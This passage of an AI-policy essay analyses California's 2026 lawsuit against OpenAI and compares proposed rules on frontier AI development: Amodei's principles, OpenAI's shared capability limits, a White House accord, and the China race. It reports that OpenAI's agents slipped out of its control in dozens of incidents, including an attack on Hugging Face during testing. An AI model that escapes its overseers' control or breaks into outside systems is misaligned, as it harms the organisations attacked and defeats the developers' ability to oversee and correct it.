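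xAI's fundraising points the same way as Google's releases, though it doesn't reveal what the company did with its training schedule. Evidence about training schedules at Meta and the Chinese developers is weaker still. A company can delay a run without announcing it, so their silence on this is poor evidence either way.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A company is more likely to take precautions during research if it has to pay for the harm that research causes. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described the case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

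California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. According to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a company culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The office counts at least 80 incidents and says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents in all of them. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public material, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reported. No court has yet tested any of these allegations.

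OpenAI responded that California's suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI company had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying misaligned behaviour. He said OpenAI would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

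OpenAI is right that other companies had similar incidents, but that does not show that its own precautions were adequate. If true, the allegation about company culture would be direct evidence that competition had weakened safety during research, but so far it is a claim by one side in a lawsuit. The public record establishes that staff missed or underestimated warnings, but not that they did so to save time.

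The state relies on general law, so it does not have to show that OpenAI released a model or passed a compute threshold. It claims that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by making misleading promises about safety. On its own, this claim could encourage companies to promise less. The state also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by putting the public at risk, which depends on OpenAI's conduct rather than its promises. It wants the court to require safe development and testing, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

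If the state wins, neglecting precautions during research would become more expensive, relative to taking them, for every company that operates in California. Companies might respond by disclosing less, which would matter because much of what outsiders know about the July attack comes from OpenAI's own reports. A legal duty to report would reduce this risk. Lehane supports a version that would require a company to promptly notify any other organisation whose security its model broke through during development or testing.

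### Common limits and the stages they would bind

A rule that applies to every company would address the race more directly, since no company would fall behind its competitors by following it. Three sets of proposals were under consideration by the end of November: Amodei's five principles for legislation, OpenAI's shared capability limits, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported. It has had some effect. ITPro quoted OpenAI as saying that its agreements with outside assessors support its commitments under the accord.

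The details of Amodei's principles in the table come mainly from Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and the ABC News report.

| Proposal | Stage it would bind | What a company would have to do | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: risk assessment | Start of training and start of internal deployment | Assess the risks of each new frontier model | According to Mathur, regulators, if the risks were unacceptable |
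| Amodei: testing and auditing | Mainly release | Submit models to a government agency or a body it licenses | Government |
| Amodei: embedded evaluators | All stages | Give outsiders access similar to an employee's | Nobody, though the evaluators could report problems |
| Amodei: speed limit on self-improvement | Between training and use in capabilities research | Wait 60 to 90 days | An agency could extend the wait |
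| Amodei: pacing | Training or deployment beyond a capability threshold | Improve safety and security to match | The law would block the work |
| OpenAI: shared limits | Progress beyond each capability threshold | Demonstrate sufficient safeguards | Not settled |
| White House accord | Safety controls across the company | Set up controls, an auditor and a board committee | Nobody outside the company |

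None of these proposals singles out small experiments with weak models. They differ most in how they treat the stages before release. Amodei's would bind a company before it begins a large training run and again before its staff use the model, leaving the company fewer unreviewed stages to move work into. The accord could also cover research, but only as far as each company chose.

OpenAI's limits would constrain only the stages that the measurements cover. Perplexity mainly measures pre-training, so a limit based on it alone would encourage companies to get more out of RL instead. GPT-4o and o3 have similar losses but very different abilities, which suggests how much companies could gain that way. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity. For the limit to work, these would have to include strong tests after RL.

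Publishing perplexity figures could also have mixed effects. In the race model, teams that know each other's capabilities usually take greater risks than teams that know nothing about them. But companies can already learn something about each other's capabilities by buying and testing each other's products, and they need a shared measure to agree on a limit. OpenAI's decision to publish its figures despite their commercial value is therefore reasonable as part of an agreement, but less clearly helpful without one.

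The legislation's threshold could also be too high to cover the harm seen so far. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential Anthropic draft, obtained by Politico, under which regulators would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Hugging Face attack did much less damage than that. Because the threshold is based on what a model threatens to do, regulators could still have blocked the model behind the attack if they had recognised what it might do, but OpenAI's staff had far better access and failed to recognise this.

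Amodei doesn't want a federal law to replace other forms of accountability. In passages of his essay that thezvi quotes, he writes that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. A company that followed every federal rule could then still face a suit like California's. That risk would discourage it from neglecting stages the rules didn't cover.

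### Enforcement, incumbents and China

Companies might comply with these rules only on paper. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law, while treating its Responsible Scaling Policy as its real policy. He points out that the major companies already test their models before release, so a law that requires testing adds little unless a bad result can block a release.

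Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask each company to name the person who can stop a run, the date the arrangement took effect, and a number outsiders can check. The company would also have to show that someone had used or tested that power, or admit that nobody had. This is an easy way to expose empty promises, and one company could do it without waiting for the rest. It would not slow anyone down by itself, and its supporters don't claim it would.

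Companies can't just agree to slow down, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. According to The Indian Express, Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. OpenAI hasn't settled what part governments should play in its proposal, so the limits it proposes could face the same legal problem.

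Some critics expect the largest companies to benefit from the rules. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply and that they would end up writing the rules. He adds that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it. Lehane proposes to limit the requirements to a few well-funded laboratories and exempt startups and researchers far from the frontier. That would protect Argil, but not a new company about to catch up with OpenAI.

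In the race model, fewer teams usually mean less risk, which is an uncomfortable defence of the incumbents. But the model covers only the risk of disaster and leaves out the power that one or two companies would gain without challengers. A fair compromise would be to have regulators choose the tests instead of the companies, and to help new entrants pay for them.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. According to ABC News, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If a 90-day wait delayed every new generation by a full 90 days, and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. The loss would probably be smaller, because researchers would keep working with older models during each wait.

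thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and notes that the United States has other ways to slow Chinese developers, such as tighter controls on chips. These controls may make an agreement harder, however. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". Trump also rejected a slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". In the model's terms, both governments are behaving as if e were close to 1.

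Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down would not be enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, Common Dreams reported. A worldwide ban would remove the prize that companies are racing for. A ban only in the United States would face the same problem with China as a slowdown, but the problem would be worse.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have checked each other before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. An unreleased model is harder to inspect than a missile, because even its developer has to test it to find out what it can do.
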